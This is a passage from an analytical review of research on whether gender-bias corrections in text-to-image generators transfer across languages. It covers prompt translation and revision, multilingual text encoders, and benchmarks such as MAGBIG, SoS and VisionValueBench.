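The experiment establishes that the revision step can put stereotypes into pictures by itself, so a developer who debiases only the image model would miss them. But all its prompts were in English, for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India.

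### Language or place?

In the rest of the benchmark, language and place mostly change together. The baseline prompt is in English and names no place, while the prompt for Finland is in Finnish and names the country. A high score for Finland could therefore come from the language or the place name.

The lists of distinctive words suggest that the place matters more than the prompt's language. Prompts about India produced kurtas, saris and rickshaws in both English and Hindi. German prompts produced timber and pretzels for Germany, but the Alps and chalets for Switzerland. French and Italian prompts about Switzerland also produced the Alps and chalets.

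In a case study of Switzerland, Urman and colleagues tried to separate the effect of prompt language from that of prompt revision. They made one set of images from prompts in German, French or Italian, a second from English prompts that ended in "in Switzerland", and a third from GPT-Image's revisions of those English prompts. They then compared descriptions of the images with descriptions of the unrevised English baseline. They report that revision alone produced a median distance of 0.78 with SDXL and 0.69 with Flux. Changing both the language and the revision produced slightly larger distances, 0.85 to 0.89 with SDXL and 0.71 to 0.75 with Flux. They conclude that revision has an effect in addition to that of language.

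That is probably right, but the numbers are hard to interpret. In the main experiment, images from unrevised prompts about the United States were already 0.53 to 0.60 away from the baseline, so much of a distance like 0.78 may be unrelated to revision. The researchers give no separate figure for language and didn't remove images that failed to show what the prompt asked for, which could inflate the apparent effect of language. GPT-Image revised only the English prompts in the case study, so it doesn't test what happens when a system revises German prompts.

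DALL-E 3 refused 72% of political prompts for mainland China, 66% for Taiwan, 52% for Ukraine with prompts in Ukrainian, and 50% for Russia, but under 17% for the English-speaking places. GPT-Image refused less often and more evenly, and Imagen refused none. A user whose prompt DALL-E 3 refuses gets no benefit from any correction. Here too, the benchmark can't show whether the Chinese language or the mention of China caused the refusals.

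The biggest gap in WORLDVIEW for the question of debiasing is that every non-English prompt names a place. DALL-E 3 rewrote the plain English prompt "a family" to describe an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children, which looks like the correction OpenAI described in 2023. It rewrote an Arabic prompt about a person doing sports in Egypt to describe someone "of Egyptian descent", which is reasonable because the user had named Egypt. WORLDVIEW doesn't show how it would have rewritten "a family" in Arabic with no country named. If it inferred from the language where the family lived, only people writing in English would get the mixed family.

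Park, An and colleagues (2025) present related evidence on gender in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*. They studied open image generators in which a language model interprets the prompt under standing instructions, called a system prompt. When they removed these instructions, the embeddings of neutral job prompts became less gendered. They also had the language model turn its internal representation of the prompt back into words. These often mentioned a gender that the user hadn't, and the people in the finished images matched the words in 64% of cases.

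Their remedy is to have the language model write a new instruction for each prompt. The model works out which stereotypes the prompt might trigger, then asks for variety only in what the user left open. This reduced the bias in their tests, but added 5% to the running time of one model and 23% to that of another. The method doesn't depend on English words, so it might work for a German prompt too, but all their examples are in English.

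### Gender added and lost in translation

Even if a system translates every prompt into English, the translation can specify a gender that the original left open. Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". Suppose a user writes "O bir doktor" and the translator, which has to choose a pronoun, writes "He is a doctor." A rule like the one in DALL-E 2, which applies only when the prompt leaves the gender open, would then add nothing, and the image model would draw a man, as the prompt specifies. An English user who types "a doctor" would get a woman about half the time.

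Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, measured how often translators make this choice. They collected 3,950 sentences to translate into English from Turkish, Finnish, Persian, Indonesian, Estonian and Azerbaijani, which all lack gendered pronouns. In sentences about leadership and professional success, GPT-4 and Google Translate chose male pronouns four to six times as often as female ones. If a translator chose pronouns at these rates for every prompt about a doctor and never used neutral wording, women would make up only 14% to 20% of the doctors, even if the correction worked perfectly in English.

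GPT-4 was correct on 89% of the sentences where the context determined the pronoun, but on only 36% of the whole set. Those sentences make up about 40% of the set, so they account for nearly all of its correct answers. When the context left the pronoun open, GPT-4 almost never kept it neutral. That part of the test may be harsh, because the reference answers use "one" as the neutral pronoun ("one is happy"), which few people would write. The GPT-4 version also dates from June 2023, and newer models may do better.

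Newer studies still find a masculine default, though mostly in translation into languages other than English. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) reports that every system it tested preferred masculine forms when translating neutral Basque job titles into gendered languages such as Spanish and French. Translating into English is less risky because most English job titles have no gender. The Turkish prompt "bir doktor" becomes "a doctor", so the correction works as intended.

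Translating a longer prompt into English can add a gender that the original doesn't specify. The Turkish prompt "ofisinde çalışan bir doktor" means a doctor working in his or her office, and the natural English translation needs a "his" or a "her". Benchmarks made of short prompts such as "a photo of a doctor" would miss this kind of error.

Translation can also remove a gender that the user stated. If the translator turns "Doktorin" (German for a female doctor) into "doctor", the correction works as designed on a prompt with no stated gender, and the generator draws a man half the time.

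In a system like DALL-E 3, a single language model could read the Turkish text and write the English prompt. It could then avoid these errors by writing "a doctor" when the Turkish uses the genderless pronoun "o". Translation models can improve too. Zahraei and Emami trained mBART-50, an open translation model, on Turkish, Persian and Indonesian examples, and it got 88% of their test set right. It also improved on Estonian and Azerbaijani, which weren't in the training examples, but its general translation quality fell slightly.

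### DALL-E 3 and gendered nouns

None of these translation studies generated images, so we can only infer the combined effect of a translation error and an English correction. The closest thing to a test is an experiment by Saeed and colleagues, whose generators included DALL-E 3. They ran it in April 2025, three months after Urman and colleagues found that it translated everything into English. The table shows the share of men in DALL-E 3's images for nouns whose grammatical gender contradicts the gender stereotype.

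| Source of the nouns | Masculine nouns: original / English / Chinese | Feminine nouns: original / English / Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German | 77% / 36% / 49% | 75% / 47% / 79% |
| Russian | 65% / 45% / 68% | 74% / 50% / 81% |
| Italian | 73% / 51% / 67% | 59% / 49% / 79% |
| French | 63% / 26% / 33% | 60% / 59% / 84% |
| Spanish | 77% / 43% / 64% | 55% / 49% / 80% |

In most cells, the three figures are far apart. They would be about equal if translation produced the same English text whatever the user's language.

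The masculine nouns are the weaker evidence, although they look like the clearest case. Several refer to women, such as the German "Backfisch", defined in the word list as "teenage girl". If the English prompt contained "teenage girl", it is no surprise that DALL-E 3 drew few men. Some French entries are also wrong. The list has "un sage-femme" for a midwife, although the noun is feminine, and a translator could reasonably take the masculine article to mean a male midwife.

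For the feminine nouns, the gap between the Chinese and English prompts may exist because DALL-E 3 learned from Chinese captions with more men in them. That explanation is less plausible if the image model received English text both times, since the difference would then have to come from that text. The Chinese translations may have had a more masculine meaning, or the translation back into English may have added "he" or "man". The revision step may instead have added women less often when the prompt arrived in Chinese, and only in that case would a correction have failed to carry over.

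If OpenAI's correction switched off for every non-English prompt, that would explain the German and Russian results reasonably well, since feminine nouns in those languages produced about 75% men. It would not explain the French results, which were almost the same as the English ones. The correction probably adds women for stereotypically male roles such as guards, but it isn't certain that it does so in general, because the people in OpenAI's early trial images were already mostly female.

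The revised prompts could settle much of this, because they would show whether DALL-E 3 wrote "a man", "a woman" or neither. Saeed and colleagues don't discuss the revision step. OpenAI's developer interface did return the revised text. xAI also returned it, but around March 2026 the company began returning an empty field instead. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's image generator in their study and had to drop it for this reason.

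## How text encoders link languages

GPT-Image-1.5 often did not translate prompts. A system that doesn't translate has to encode the German word "Doktor" directly, and the way its text encoder learned German determines how close it places that word to "doctor".

### Teaching an encoder more languages

OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million images with English captions. Few other languages have nearly that much data, so developers who want a multilingual CLIP usually keep the original image encoder and attach a new text encoder. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) describes three public models built roughly this way.

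The text encoder of M-CLIP learned by copying. Its developers started from XLM-R, a language model trained on text in many languages, and took 3.4 million pairs of captions. For each pair, they trained the new encoder to give the translation the embedding that CLIP gives the English original:

loss = ‖ M-CLIP("Doktor") − CLIP("doctor") ‖²

This step compares only texts, so "Doktor" gets its visual meaning entirely from "doctor", including any lean towards men. Copying the English embedding might also remove some of the effect of German grammar. If the translated captions use "Doktor" as a generic masculine, training pulls a masculine noun towards the embedding of an English word that has no masculine form.

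NLLB-CLIP takes its text encoder from NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta. An encoder built for translation should already represent a sentence and its translation in similar ways, since the model has to recover the same meaning from both. Training then matched this encoder to CLIP's image encoder, using 106,000 images whose English captions had been machine-translated into 201 languages. This also links the languages, because an image's German and English captions are both matched to the same image.

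The third model, CAPIVARA-CLIP, starts from a version of CLIP that already has a multilingual text encoder. Its developers used software to write new captions for about three million images, translated the captions into languages such as Portuguese, Hindi and Xhosa, and trained a small set of added weights on the resulting image-caption pairs.

Some newer image generators use a general-purpose language model as the text encoder. Microsoft's *Lens* (2026) describes one that uses an unchanged copy of GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI. Its image model trained on 800 million images with English captions, but the generator also follows prompts in languages such as Chinese and French. It can draw a doctor from a Chinese prompt only because GPT-OSS represents the Chinese and English words similarly enough. In tests, small versions of the generator did better on prompts in five languages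 when they used stronger language models.

The main benchmarks in *Lens* cover tasks such as counting objects and rendering legible text, not the gender of the people in the pictures. The paper's model would still be a good one for a transfer test, because its image model learned what doctors look like only from English captions. Any difference between the images for "doctor" and "Doktor" must therefore come from the language model or from how the image model uses its output.

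### What close alignment carries across

Training a text encoder on many languages doesn't necessarily place translations close together in its embedding space. The encoder can handle both German and English well and still keep their sentences in separate regions. Training on translations, as M-CLIP's developers did, is meant to prevent this.

Close alignment between English and German helps a debiasing correction made in English carry over to German, but it also carries over English stereotypes. If the alignment is loose, German prompts may not pick up those stereotypes, but "Doktor" can keep whatever associations the model learned from German text or captions.

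How close is close enough? Let *m* be the average embedding of pictures of male doctors and *f* the average for female doctors. For a phrase with embedding *e*, scaled to length 1, the lean towards men is:

lean = *e* · *m* − *e* · *f*

Suppose a developer has brought the lean of "doctor" to exactly zero, and that the cosine similarity between "doctor" and "Doktor" is now *s*. Then "Doktor" can still lean either way by at most:

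largest remaining lean = √(1 − *s*²) × ‖*m* − *f*‖

The last factor is the largest lean that any phrase could have. At a similarity of 0.99, "Doktor" can have up to 14% of that maximum, and at 0.9 up to 44%. A similarity of 0.9 therefore doesn't rule out a large lean. These are worst cases, in which the two words differ only in gender, but gender probably accounts for much of the difference between "doctor" and "Doktor".

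M-CLIP copied CLIP's English embeddings once, during training, along with any stereotypes in them. A later repair to CLIP's text encoder, such as the one in *LightFair*, does not change M-CLIP, which has its own weights. Developers would have to repeat the copying from the repaired encoder or repair M-CLIP directly. Repairing CLIP before copying looks more promising, since the new encoder would learn the corrected embeddings as its targets in every language.

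Some evidence suggests that multilingual training can even out a model's abilities across languages. *Disparities in Negation Understanding Across Languages in Vision-Language Models* tested whether models recognize captions that say something is absent. Standard CLIP did no better than chance in languages with non-Latin scripts, while a multilingual CLIP had the highest and most even accuracy across seven languages. But Chung, Shin and colleagues report in *uCLIP* that existing multilingual models are consistently poor at matching captions with images in Czech, Finnish, Croatian, Hungarian and Romanian.

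### Bias in three multilingual encoders

Al Sahili and colleagues tested whether M-CLIP, NLLB-CLIP and CAPIVARA-CLIP carry stereotypes between languages, using English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Slovenian, Hindi, Xhosa, Turkish, Farsi and Finnish. They measured how close each portrait in a set lay to phrases about crime, about trustworthiness and friendliness ("communion"), and about power and status ("agency"). They used existing portraits rather than generating images: about 11,000 from FairFace, a data set balanced by gender and race, and 4,934 from PATA, a data set made for measuring bias.

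They conclude that every multilingual model has a stronger gender bias than its English-only baseline. They also conclude that NLLB-CLIP's shared encoder carries English gender stereotypes into languages without grammatical gender, and that "loosely coupled" encoders largely avoid this. If true, this would be direct evidence for the half of the argument above about stereotypes.

The results tables in the first version of the paper, from May 2025, don't support three skew figures in its text. The text gives NLLB-CLIP's gender–crime skew in English as 2.58, eleven times that of the original CLIP, but both tables give 0.07. One table lists 2.58 under race and crime, and the other lists it under gender and agency. The text also gives NLLB-CLIP an average gender–crime skew of 3.11 in Turkish, Farsi and Finnish, but the table's FairFace values are 0.11, 0.59 and 0.26, which average 0.32. For CAPIVARA-CLIP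 in Spanish, the text gives 3.32 and the table gives 1.05.

For two of the three English-only baselines, all three gender scores are identical to two decimals on FairFace and PATA. The two datasets contain different faces, so at least one set of scores is probably a copying error. As reported, the baselines score 0.23, 0.45 and 1.19 for gender and crime on FairFace. NLLB-CLIP scores 0.07, lower than all three, which contradicts the claim that every multilingual model is worse.

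Even with the right numbers in the right places, the score would be hard to use. For groups A and B, let p be the average cosine similarity between a group's portraits and a phrase. The skew is:

skew = |p_A − p_B| / (the smaller of |p_A| and |p_B|)

The same difference in similarity produces a much larger skew when the similarities are close to zero. If men's portraits have an average similarity of 0.25 to a phrase and women's have 0.24, the skew is about 0.04. If the averages are 0.012 and 0.002, the skew is 5. Cosine similarities can also be zero or negative, so the score has no upper limit. NLLB-CLIP's skew for race and crime in Finnish is 17.27 on FairFace and 18.13 on PATA, against 2.58 and 6.35 in English. It is hard to believe that the model is so much more racist in Finnish. Some of the Finnish similarities were probably close to zero.

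This matters especially when comparing languages. If an encoder handles a language poorly, phrases in that language may not match any portrait well, so the similarities shrink and the ratio grows. A model could then look more biased in Xhosa than in English only because it handles Xhosa less well. The difference between the two averages would be more stable, though it would still depend on how widely a model's similarities vary.

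The averages below come from the paper's results by language for gender and crime on the PATA portraits.

| Model | English | Turkish, Farsi, Finnish | Spanish, French, Slovenian | Hindi, Portuguese, Xhosa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M-CLIP | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| NLLB-CLIP | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| CAPIVARA-CLIP | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

M-CLIP and CAPIVARA-CLIP have a higher skew in English than in any of the other groups, although some single languages exceed it (Hindi reaches 1.29 in M-CLIP and Xhosa 1.20 in CAPIVARA-CLIP). Grammatical gender makes little difference here. NLLB-CLIP has a higher skew in Turkish, Farsi and Finnish than in English on both sets of portraits, but if a stereotype had carried over from English, one would expect a sizeable skew in English too. The score also can't show that a stereotype carried over from one language to another, because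 it ignores direction. If men were closer to "criminal" in English and women were closer to it in Turkish, the two skews would look alike.

It is also odd that the paper describes M-CLIP as loosely coupled. M-CLIP has one text encoder for all its languages, and its developers trained that encoder directly to reproduce English embeddings, so it should be the most closely tied to English of the three models.

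The tables show that measured skew differs a great deal between languages within one model, and that the pattern differs between models, so a model's English score is a poor guide to its scores in other languages. Part of that variation is probably noise. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) reports that small changes to the test images, such as a slightly blurred background, can shift the bias scores of CLIP models by up to 43%.

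In the version they published in December 2025, Al Sahili and colleagues keep their main conclusions and add SigLIP-2, a multilingual model that its developers had debiased. They report that it has lower skews for agency and communion, but that it inherits the crime associations of English and amplifies them in Xhosa. This comes closer to testing whether debiasing carries over to other languages, and the mixed result is plausible. But a test of transfer would also need results from the same model without debiasing, in each language.

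### When the language overrides the meaning

A weak link between languages can be visible in the pictures an image generator produces. If a user asks in Finnish for a photo of a German person, the model should draw a German, but it may instead respond to the Finnish and add snow and a forest. *SoS*, short for "surface over semantics", measures how often a model responds to a prompt's language and script (the surface) instead of its meaning (the semantics).

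The researchers combined 171 cultural identities, such as "German", with the words "person", "woman" and "man" in three short templates. Native speakers translated the prompts from English into 13 other languages, and seven open models drew one image for each prompt, about 150,000 in all. For the Finnish prompt about a German, the score is:

SoS = cos(picture, average picture of Germans) − cos(picture, average picture from Finnish prompts)

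The first average covers prompts about Germans in all 14 languages, and the second covers Finnish prompts about all 171 identities. Both pool the images from all seven models. A positive score means that the picture follows the prompt's meaning, and a negative score means that it follows the prompt's language. The score sensibly compares pictures only with other pictures, since a score that also embedded the text would depend on how well CLIP encodes Finnish.

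To validate the score, three annotators of German, Indian and Chinese background chose among five identities for each of 450 images: the one in the prompt, one that matched the prompt's language, and three picked at random. The score agreed with the majority on 74.0% of the images, or 79.1% without the English prompts. The usual method, which compares the image with a caption, agreed on 78.2% overall and 76.3% without English, so the new score is slightly better outside English but worse overall. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other, mostly because they chose differently among the random options.

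Only AltDiffusion, one of the multilingual models, had a positive average (0.05). The bilingual Kandinsky 3 averaged −0.007, its predecessor Kandinsky 2.1 averaged −0.043, and the English-oriented Stable Diffusion XL had the lowest average, −0.048. AltDiffusion still followed the language more than the meaning for prompts in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which its developers had not trained it on. FLUX.1-dev did so most strongly in Korean, Finnish, Japanese and Chinese.

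Six of the seven models, all except AltDiffusion, have a "strong" surface tendency in at least two languages. The researchers define "strong" as being in the lowest quarter of the 98 combinations of model and language, so about 25 have to count as strong, however small the effect is. The main result is therefore that the strong combinations are spread over six models, not that the effects are large.

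The generated images are more convincing evidence. More than 68% of the images that a Stable Diffusion model generated for Finnish prompts contained trees. More than 16% of the descriptions of AltDiffusion's images for Hindi prompts mentioned a sari, although Indians were only one of 171 identities. Kandinsky 3 produced butterflies and dreamlike scenes for prompts in Amharic and several Asian languages, which suggests that it captured little of the prompts' meaning.

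To find out where this begins, the researchers took the prompt's representation from every fourth layer of the text encoders in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Kandinsky 3 and passed it straight to the image model. The scores were only slightly negative for nearly all languages with early layers, and became more negative with later ones. In Kandinsky 3, however, the scores for European languages moved back towards zero from layer 20 on, while those for most Asian languages kept falling.

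The paper suggests that an encoder with little exposure to a language falls back on surface cues, and that later layers amplify this. That may well be right for the last layers of Kandinsky 3, where European and Asian languages diverge. The early layers are weaker evidence because pictures made from them often look like abstract noise, as the paper says. A picture that shows neither a German nor anything Finnish should score near zero, so some of the growth across layers may only mean that the pictures become recognizable.

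*SoS* doesn't test gender bias or any correction, but its results suggest which corrections may fail in other languages. An edit to the concept "doctor" can help only if the prompt activates that concept. Prompts in the languages AltDiffusion was trained on probably do. If a model responds mainly to the fact that a prompt is in Korean, rather than to what it means, the edit will have little effect.

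### Newer systems and the values they show

Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, found almost the opposite in newer systems, where the language of the prompt made little difference. They built VisionValueBench, a set of 2,773 everyday scenes that leave open which values the picture expresses, and used 960 of them. For example, a picture of a family setting the rules for their home might show the parents dictating the rules or the children helping to write them.

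The scenes cover six contrasts from the work of Geert Hofstede, a researcher who compared cultures through surveys. They include high against low power distance, meaning how far people accept unequal authority, and individualism against obligation to the group. For each image, three AI models looked for visible evidence of either side of the contrast, three models checked that evidence, and a majority decided. With A and B as the two sides, a system's score is:

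S = (images showing only A − images showing only B) / (images showing A, B or both)

A change of 0.1 therefore means a net shift of ten images in every hundred that show either side. The automatic judgments agreed with human reviewers 84.2% of the time on 60 images. The chance-corrected agreement was 0.65, about as high as among the reviewers themselves.

The six systems were Nano Banana 2, GPT-Image-2, MAI-Image-2.6-Flash, HiDream-O1, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4. They mostly leaned the same way, for example towards equality between parents and children and towards enjoyment over restraint. Switching the prompts from English to Chinese, with no country mentioned, reversed none of the 36 scores (one for each system on each of six contrasts). Scores typically moved by 0.07, and at most by 0.20. For the family rules, all twelve pictures, in both languages, showed parents and children working together.

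No score changed sign, but that is weak evidence by itself because a score of −0.7 could move a long way and still be negative. The sizes of the changes are more informative. After allowing for the number of comparisons, Lyu and colleagues could not distinguish any of the 36 changes from zero. Changing the country in the prompt had a clearer effect. When they replaced "the United States" with "China" in the English instruction "Set the scene in the United States", nine of the 36 scores changed detectably, and power distance rose by an average of 0.31. This fits the word lists in WORLDVIEW, where the place in the prompt also seemed to matter more than the language.

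### How both results can be right

The two studies tested different systems. Most of the generators in *SoS* date from 2022 to 2024, and several have text encoders that were trained mainly on English. Those in VisionValueBench are newer, and Lyu and colleagues kept the prompt-rewriting step in those that had one. If a language model expands a Chinese prompt or translates it into English before the image model receives it, a weak link between the two languages in the text encoder may not matter.

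Rewriting the prompt affects the pictures. On a slightly different version of the score, HiDream-O1 leaned towards tolerating uncertainty without its rewriting step (−0.36) and towards avoiding uncertainty with it (+0.18). This shift is bigger than any from switching to Chinese. Comparing English and Chinese prompts without rewriting would better show how well the encoders themselves link the two languages.

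The choice of languages also favours a finding of stability. In early trials, the open models followed Hindi and Thai prompts less reliably. HiDream-O1 without rewriting drew no married couple in either language when asked for one spending their leisure time. Lyu and colleagues therefore tested only the three commercial systems in Hindi and Thai, where the typical changes were again small, at 0.07 and 0.08. Leaving out the open models was reasonable for a study of values, since values can't be judged from a picture of the wrong scene. But it removed the cases in which the language was most likely to override the meaning, which *SoS* kept.

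The studies also measured different things. The SoS score responds to anything that makes pictures from one language look alike, such as faces, clothes, snow or colours. VisionValueBench assesses how the people in a scene treat each other. If a Chinese prompt changed the family's faces and furniture but still showed the children at the table with a say in the rules, the SoS score would show a large effect of language and VisionValueBench would show none.

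Gender could follow either pattern, since neither study measured it. Systems that link languages closely or translate their prompts should have the same defaults across languages, and a correction made in English should carry over to the others. But DALL-E 3 translated its prompts, and Saeed and colleagues still found more men in its images for Chinese prompts than for English ones.

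## Measured bias in English, German and other high-resource languages

Saeed and colleagues compared languages using nouns with an unusual grammatical gender. Friedrich and colleagues used ordinary job titles, such as "accountant" and "nurse", to compare nine languages, and Klassert and colleagues used them to compare English with German. Most of these languages are high-resource, meaning that developers have plenty of text and captioned images to train models on.

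Both studies show how much bias can differ between two languages in the same model. If the gap is large, a model that passes a bias test in English may fail the same test in German. Neither study measured a model before and after debiasing in English, so neither can show whether a correction carried over to other languages.

### How MAGBIG controls its prompts

Friedrich and colleagues' benchmark, MAGBIG, covers 150 occupations and 20 adjectives, such as "ambitious" and "gentle", in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. Every occupation appears in at least two wordings, which brings the total to 3,630 prompts. The researchers ran the prompts through five image generators until each generator had produced 100 pictures with a visible face for every prompt, more than 1.8 million in all. FairFace, a face classifier, then sorted the faces by perceived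 gender. On about 2,000 photographs of real people, its classifications matched their self-reported gender 97.3% of the time.

A difference in measured bias between two languages means little if their prompts differ in meaning. The direct prompts, which name the occupation, all follow the template "A photo of the face of a [occupation]". A translation system might translate the opening differently for a baker than for a plumber. To prevent this, the team translated all the prompts once, found the longest opening shared by at least a third of the translations, and translated the prompts again, forcing each one to start with that opening. One native speaker per language then checked the results.

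The team also wanted translations to use the generic masculine in the five languages that have gendered job titles (Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish). Software matched the English job title to a noun in the translation and checked the noun's grammatical gender. If the noun wasn't masculine, the team sampled 100 more translations and kept the most likely one with a masculine noun. Most of these cases involved jobs such as "nurse" and "maid", which translation systems tend to make feminine.

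This makes the prompts consistent across languages, but not always natural. A German speaker who wants a picture of a nurse may well type the feminine "Krankenschwester", which MAGBIG's rule excludes. MAGBIG's German results come from prompts that use the generic masculine strictly, which isn't quite how German users write.

### Large differences between languages

MultiFusion and AltDiffusion, two of the five models, were clearly skewed in every language they support. MultiFusion supports English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and AltDiffusion supports all of the nine languages except German. On occupations, MultiFusion had the higher mean absolute deviation (MAD). On adjectives, the two had similar MADs, both lower than on occupations, presumably because "an ambitious person" suggests a gender less strongly than "a plumber" does.

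The paper's charts include a line for chance that is too high. The researchers took each prompt's share of women from a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which puts the line at a MAD of about 0.08. If a model chose the gender of each of 100 pictures by tossing a coin, the standard deviation would be only 0.05 and the MAD about 0.04. This doesn't affect the main finding, since the supported languages are far above both values. But a model with a MAD of 0.07 would look unbiased on these charts when it isn't.

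The size of the skew depended heavily on the language. Switching MultiFusion from French to Spanish raised it substantially. The paper's title describes this as magnifying stereotypes, though a Spanish speaker who switched to French would see the skew fall by the same amount. In a small demonstration, the researchers gave AltDiffusion the same six random seeds in each language. "Dentist" produced six women in Chinese and six men in Arabic. Six pictures per language are weak evidence, but they illustrate what users might notice.

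A correction just strong enough to balance MultiFusion's French pictures would probably be too weak for Spanish.

### Why grammar doesn't predict the score

Masculine job titles don't seem to fully explain the bias, because the MAD scores did not follow how much each language marks gender. In the classification Friedrich and colleagues used, five of their languages have gendered nouns for people, English and Japanese mark gender only in pronouns, and Korean and Chinese don't mark it at all. French and Spanish treat job titles in much the same way, but MultiFusion was far more skewed in Spanish. The languages without gendered nouns were skewed too.

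TU Darmstadt's press release *Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role stereotypes* (2025) quotes Alexander Fraser, one of the study's researchers, as saying that "language structures have a considerable influence" on the bias, but it also reports that bias varies across languages without a clear link to grammatical structures. Both statements can be true because MAD ignores direction. If masculine nouns push every occupation towards men, MAD rises for engineers and may fall for nurses.

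A smaller experiment had a similar result. Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert (2025), in *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images*, asked DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1 for pictures of groups of people in 50 scientific and technical jobs and 20 social and educational ones. They wrote each prompt in English, in German with the generic masculine ("Geologen"), and in German with the pair form, which names both genders ("Geologen und Geologinnen"). They themselves classified the people in the pictures. The table shows the share of men.

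| Model and type of job | English | German masculine | German pair form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.1, technical | 74% | 83% | 53% |
| FLUX.1, social | 36% | 60% | 31% |
| DALL-E 3, technical | 72% | 72% | 63% |
| DALL-E 3, social | 40% | 52% | 54% |

With FLUX.1, prompts using German masculine nouns produced more men than English prompts did for both types of job. The share of men rose from 74% to 83% in technical jobs and from 36% to 60% in social jobs. The masculine nouns therefore moved technical jobs further from an even split and social jobs slightly closer to one.

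When Friedrich and colleagues had three language models sort MAGBIG's occupations, the models classified 82 as stereotypically male and 68 as stereotypically female. With this mix, a general push towards men could largely cancel out in the average. The lack of a link between grammar and MAD is therefore weak evidence that grammar doesn't matter. It is weaker still for MultiFusion, because English is the only one of its five languages without gendered job titles.

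The size of the effect remains unclear. Böckling and colleagues generated only one picture per job and wording, so FLUX.1's nine-point gap for technical jobs could be due to chance. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.07 even if it treats everyone in a group picture as a separate observation, which favors finding a gap. The gap for social jobs is clearer. Saeed and colleagues report a far larger effect, with masculine nouns in five languages producing 73% men on average, compared with 22% for the English translations. But several of their nouns are rare or dated, such as "Backfisch" for a teenage girl, and a model that can't interpret the word may draw a man by default, so the effect on common job titles is probably smaller.

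Gendered job titles are a simple reason to expect some effect. A German caption for a photograph of a particular female doctor will usually use "Ärztin", so the masculine "Arzt" will appear mostly under photographs of men, even if the captions are accurate and half of all doctors are women. English uses "doctor" for both. A model could learn from such German captions that "Arzt" means a man without learning any stereotype about medicine, and removing the English stereotype would not correct this.

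People could also disagree about whether "Arzt" should produce women half the time, since some who write it have a man in mind and others mean any doctor. MAGBIG treats the word as fully neutral, which is how the generic masculine is supposed to work. But *Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2026) reports that psycholinguistic studies show masculine generics are not neutral for readers either. A developer could reasonably accept slightly more men for "Arzt" than for "doctor", but 80% men would be hard to justify.

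One result from an early version of MAGBIG, which included Russian, also looks like an effect of grammar. Russian prompts of the form "an ambitious person" produced almost only male faces. The Russian word for "person" is masculine, whereas the German, French, Italian and Spanish words are feminine. However, the researchers later dropped Russian because their experts weren't satisfied with the translations, so translation errors may have played a part.

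### Describing the work instead of naming the job

The simplest remedy for a user is to avoid the masculine noun. Friedrich and colleagues tested indirect prompts, which describe the work without naming the occupation, so "an accountant" becomes "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". These prompts lowered the MAD on average, but the scores stayed well above chance.

These results are the closest MAGBIG comes to a before-and-after test, because they give a score with and without the remedy in each language. With AltDiffusion, the change was statistically significant in seven of the eight languages it supports, all but Chinese, and was largest in French. With MultiFusion, the change was significant in French, German and Italian but not in English or Spanish. A developer who tested the remedy on MultiFusion only in English might have abandoned it even though it worked in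 French.

The researchers wrote the remedy separately in every language, so this isn't cross-lingual transfer. The p-value for English was 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the English improvement may well be real too, and the results don't prove that the languages responded differently.

With AltDiffusion, indirect prompts reduced the skew in English, Japanese and Korean even though the direct prompts in those languages contained no masculine noun to avoid, so something else must have caused the reduction. One likely cause is that the model recognized the occupation less well and so had less of a stereotype to draw on. Consistent with this, pictures from indirect prompts matched the job title less closely, as measured by CLIP, though they still matched it much better than they matched "a photo of the face of a person". Indirect prompts also raised the median number of attempts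 needed to produce 100 pictures with a visible face, from 109 to 122 for MultiFusion and from 108 to 114 for AltDiffusion.

Part of this drawback is harmless. Indirect prompts often produced a person at work with a large background instead of a close portrait, and many users would be happy with that.

The indirect prompts are also awkward. The English one for a dental assistant reads "a person who assists dentist as a profession", which users are unlikely to type. Its German translation avoids a masculine noun for the assistant but uses the masculine "Zahnarzt" for the dentist. In German, French, Italian and Spanish, the rewording replaces a masculine noun with a feminine one, because the word for "person" is feminine in all four. Some of the improvement in those languages could come from the feminine noun. A more natural neutral description might do better or worse.

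### The gender star, the pair form and feminine nouns

The gender star, as in "Jurist\*in", joins the masculine and feminine forms of a German noun into one word. Friedrich and colleagues found that star prompts had a slightly lower MAD than direct or indirect prompts. Images from star prompts matched the job title slightly less well than those from direct prompts, but slightly better than those from indirect prompts. On this evidence, the star seems to be the best of the neutral wordings.

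However, the lower score partly hides a reversal. Direct prompts produced more men than women for most occupations, while prompts with the star produced more women than men for most. The likely reason is that the star form shares a token, the feminine ending, with "Juristin". Star forms are rare in training data, so the star itself probably has little effect. The star form could produce a female lawyer where the English prompt produced a male one, but not the reverse. The feminine form has an even bigger advantage for doctors, because the researchers wrote "Ärzt\*in", which begins like "Ärztin" and not like "Arzt".

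They suggest teaching models a single token for "\*in" or adding star forms to the training captions. Either change would have to be made specifically for German. English job titles have no equivalent of the star, so a developer who tests only in English will not see the problem.

The pair form explicitly mentions women. In the experiment by Böckling and colleagues, it cut the share of men in FLUX.1's images of technical jobs from 83% to 53%, close to an even split. In images of social jobs, where women usually dominate, it overshot, reducing the share of men from 60% with the masculine form to 31%. The pair form is also suited only to groups, since a picture of one geologist can't show both a "Geologe" and a "Geologin".

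DALL-E 3 responded less to the pair form, and not at all in social jobs. It probably translated the German prompts, since Urman and colleagues found that it rewrote every prompt in English, although Böckling and colleagues chose it partly because they thought it processed German without translation. Translation would explain why the German masculine and English prompts both gave 72% in technical jobs, as "Geologen" and "geologists" would both reach the image model as "geologists". The 12-point difference in social jobs could be due to chance.

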